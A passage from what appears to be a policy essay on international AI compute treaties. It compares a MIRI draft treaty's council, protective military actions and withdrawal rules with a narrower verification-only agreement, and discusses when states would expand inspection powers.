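Most of this force would belong to individual states. A member could act without the council's permission, and the council would review the action afterwards. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and presumably also a finding that its attack on another country was unjustified. The council would have little power over its founders, while smaller countries could face inspections they had no vote on and attacks that nobody had authorised in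 advance.

Scher and colleagues argue that stating these powers openly would strengthen deterrence and make misuse less likely. They reason that states will act in self-defence regardless of a treaty's terms, so it is better to agree on conditions for doing so. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

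That reasoning is more persuasive for attacks on weak states than for a dispute between nuclear powers. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified action, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might retaliate anyway. If it kept its promise only when it agreed the evidence was good, the treaty would add little protection when the evidence was unclear.

How much evidence a government demands before it responds will depend on what it fears. Let b be the harm that a response prevents if the suspect is guilty, and c the harm it causes if the suspect is innocent. On average, the response does more good than harm when the probability of guilt is above c/(b + c). If a mistaken attack would do four times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the government should be more than 80 per cent sure. If it believes that a secret project could cause human extinction,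 it might put b at 100 times c, and then a 1 per cent chance of guilt would be enough. On that calculation, even the single mismatch in the first sample might justify an attack.

An agreement that only gives warning is less exposed to this danger, because an undeclared run is not in itself a forbidden step towards catastrophe. But if members decide how to respond, powerful states may ignore a report about an ally, and a small country may suffer sanctions for something that a large one gets away with. A state could also still take military action if the text leaves it out, though it could not cite the agreement as its authority.

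The draft's rules on withdrawal address the weakness Wendt sees in collective security, which is that a member can leave and rearm. A state that left would have to place its large clusters under approved control or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are hard to make effective, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. The example agreement can tolerate a departure more easily because its purpose is to give warning, and a state's decision to stop declaring its runs would itself serve as a warning.

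### Which powers would have to grow?

A limited body does not necessarily have to keep expanding after it finds a breach. Its inspectors may need to see more if their evidence is poor, but more access will not help if a state ignores good evidence. In that case, the state's rivals have to decide how to respond.

| Problem | What would have to grow | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed segments do not match | The number of samples, and access to records from the hours in question | Access to the company's other sites |
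| Chips have unexplained working time | The quality of the meters and logs | The ban on reading customers' messages |
| A credible witness reports a secret site | The right to request a prompt visit | The lack of any general power to search businesses |
| A state refuses a visit | The members' readiness to respond together | The body's inability to enter by force |
| A dangerous model needs far fewer chips | The range of clusters that inspectors cover | Less and less, as the number of chips falls |

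In the first four cases, the body can remain without the power to command anyone. The IAEA's history supports this, because the agency gained wider access after Iraq's secret programme was discovered but still relied on governments to act on its reports. The last case best supports the sceptics, because once small clusters matter, inspectors must either search ordinary premises or miss dangerous work, whatever the rules on how they report.

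Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. They warn that this would be difficult, because the discovery of one secret data centre would make others wonder how many more there were. Still, an agreement could limit the extra inspections to that state and set an end date, so that one member's breach did not widen the body's mandate over the others.

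The MIRI draft would let powers grow faster. The head of its technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that inspectors cover or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty by consensus, so at first the United States and China could rewrite every other member's obligations. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because AI changes quickly and large groups decide slowly. Members of the example agreement could adopt the 30-day limit for urgent changes to sampling or equipment, while still requiring every state to ratify any new kind of access.

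Countries outside the agreement create a separate pressure to expand. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China halted development, the next developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Their treaty therefore has to restrain states that never joined it. The example agreement lets its members keep training, so a country cannot overtake them just by refusing to sign. Members would have less warning of what that country was doing and would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, as they do now.
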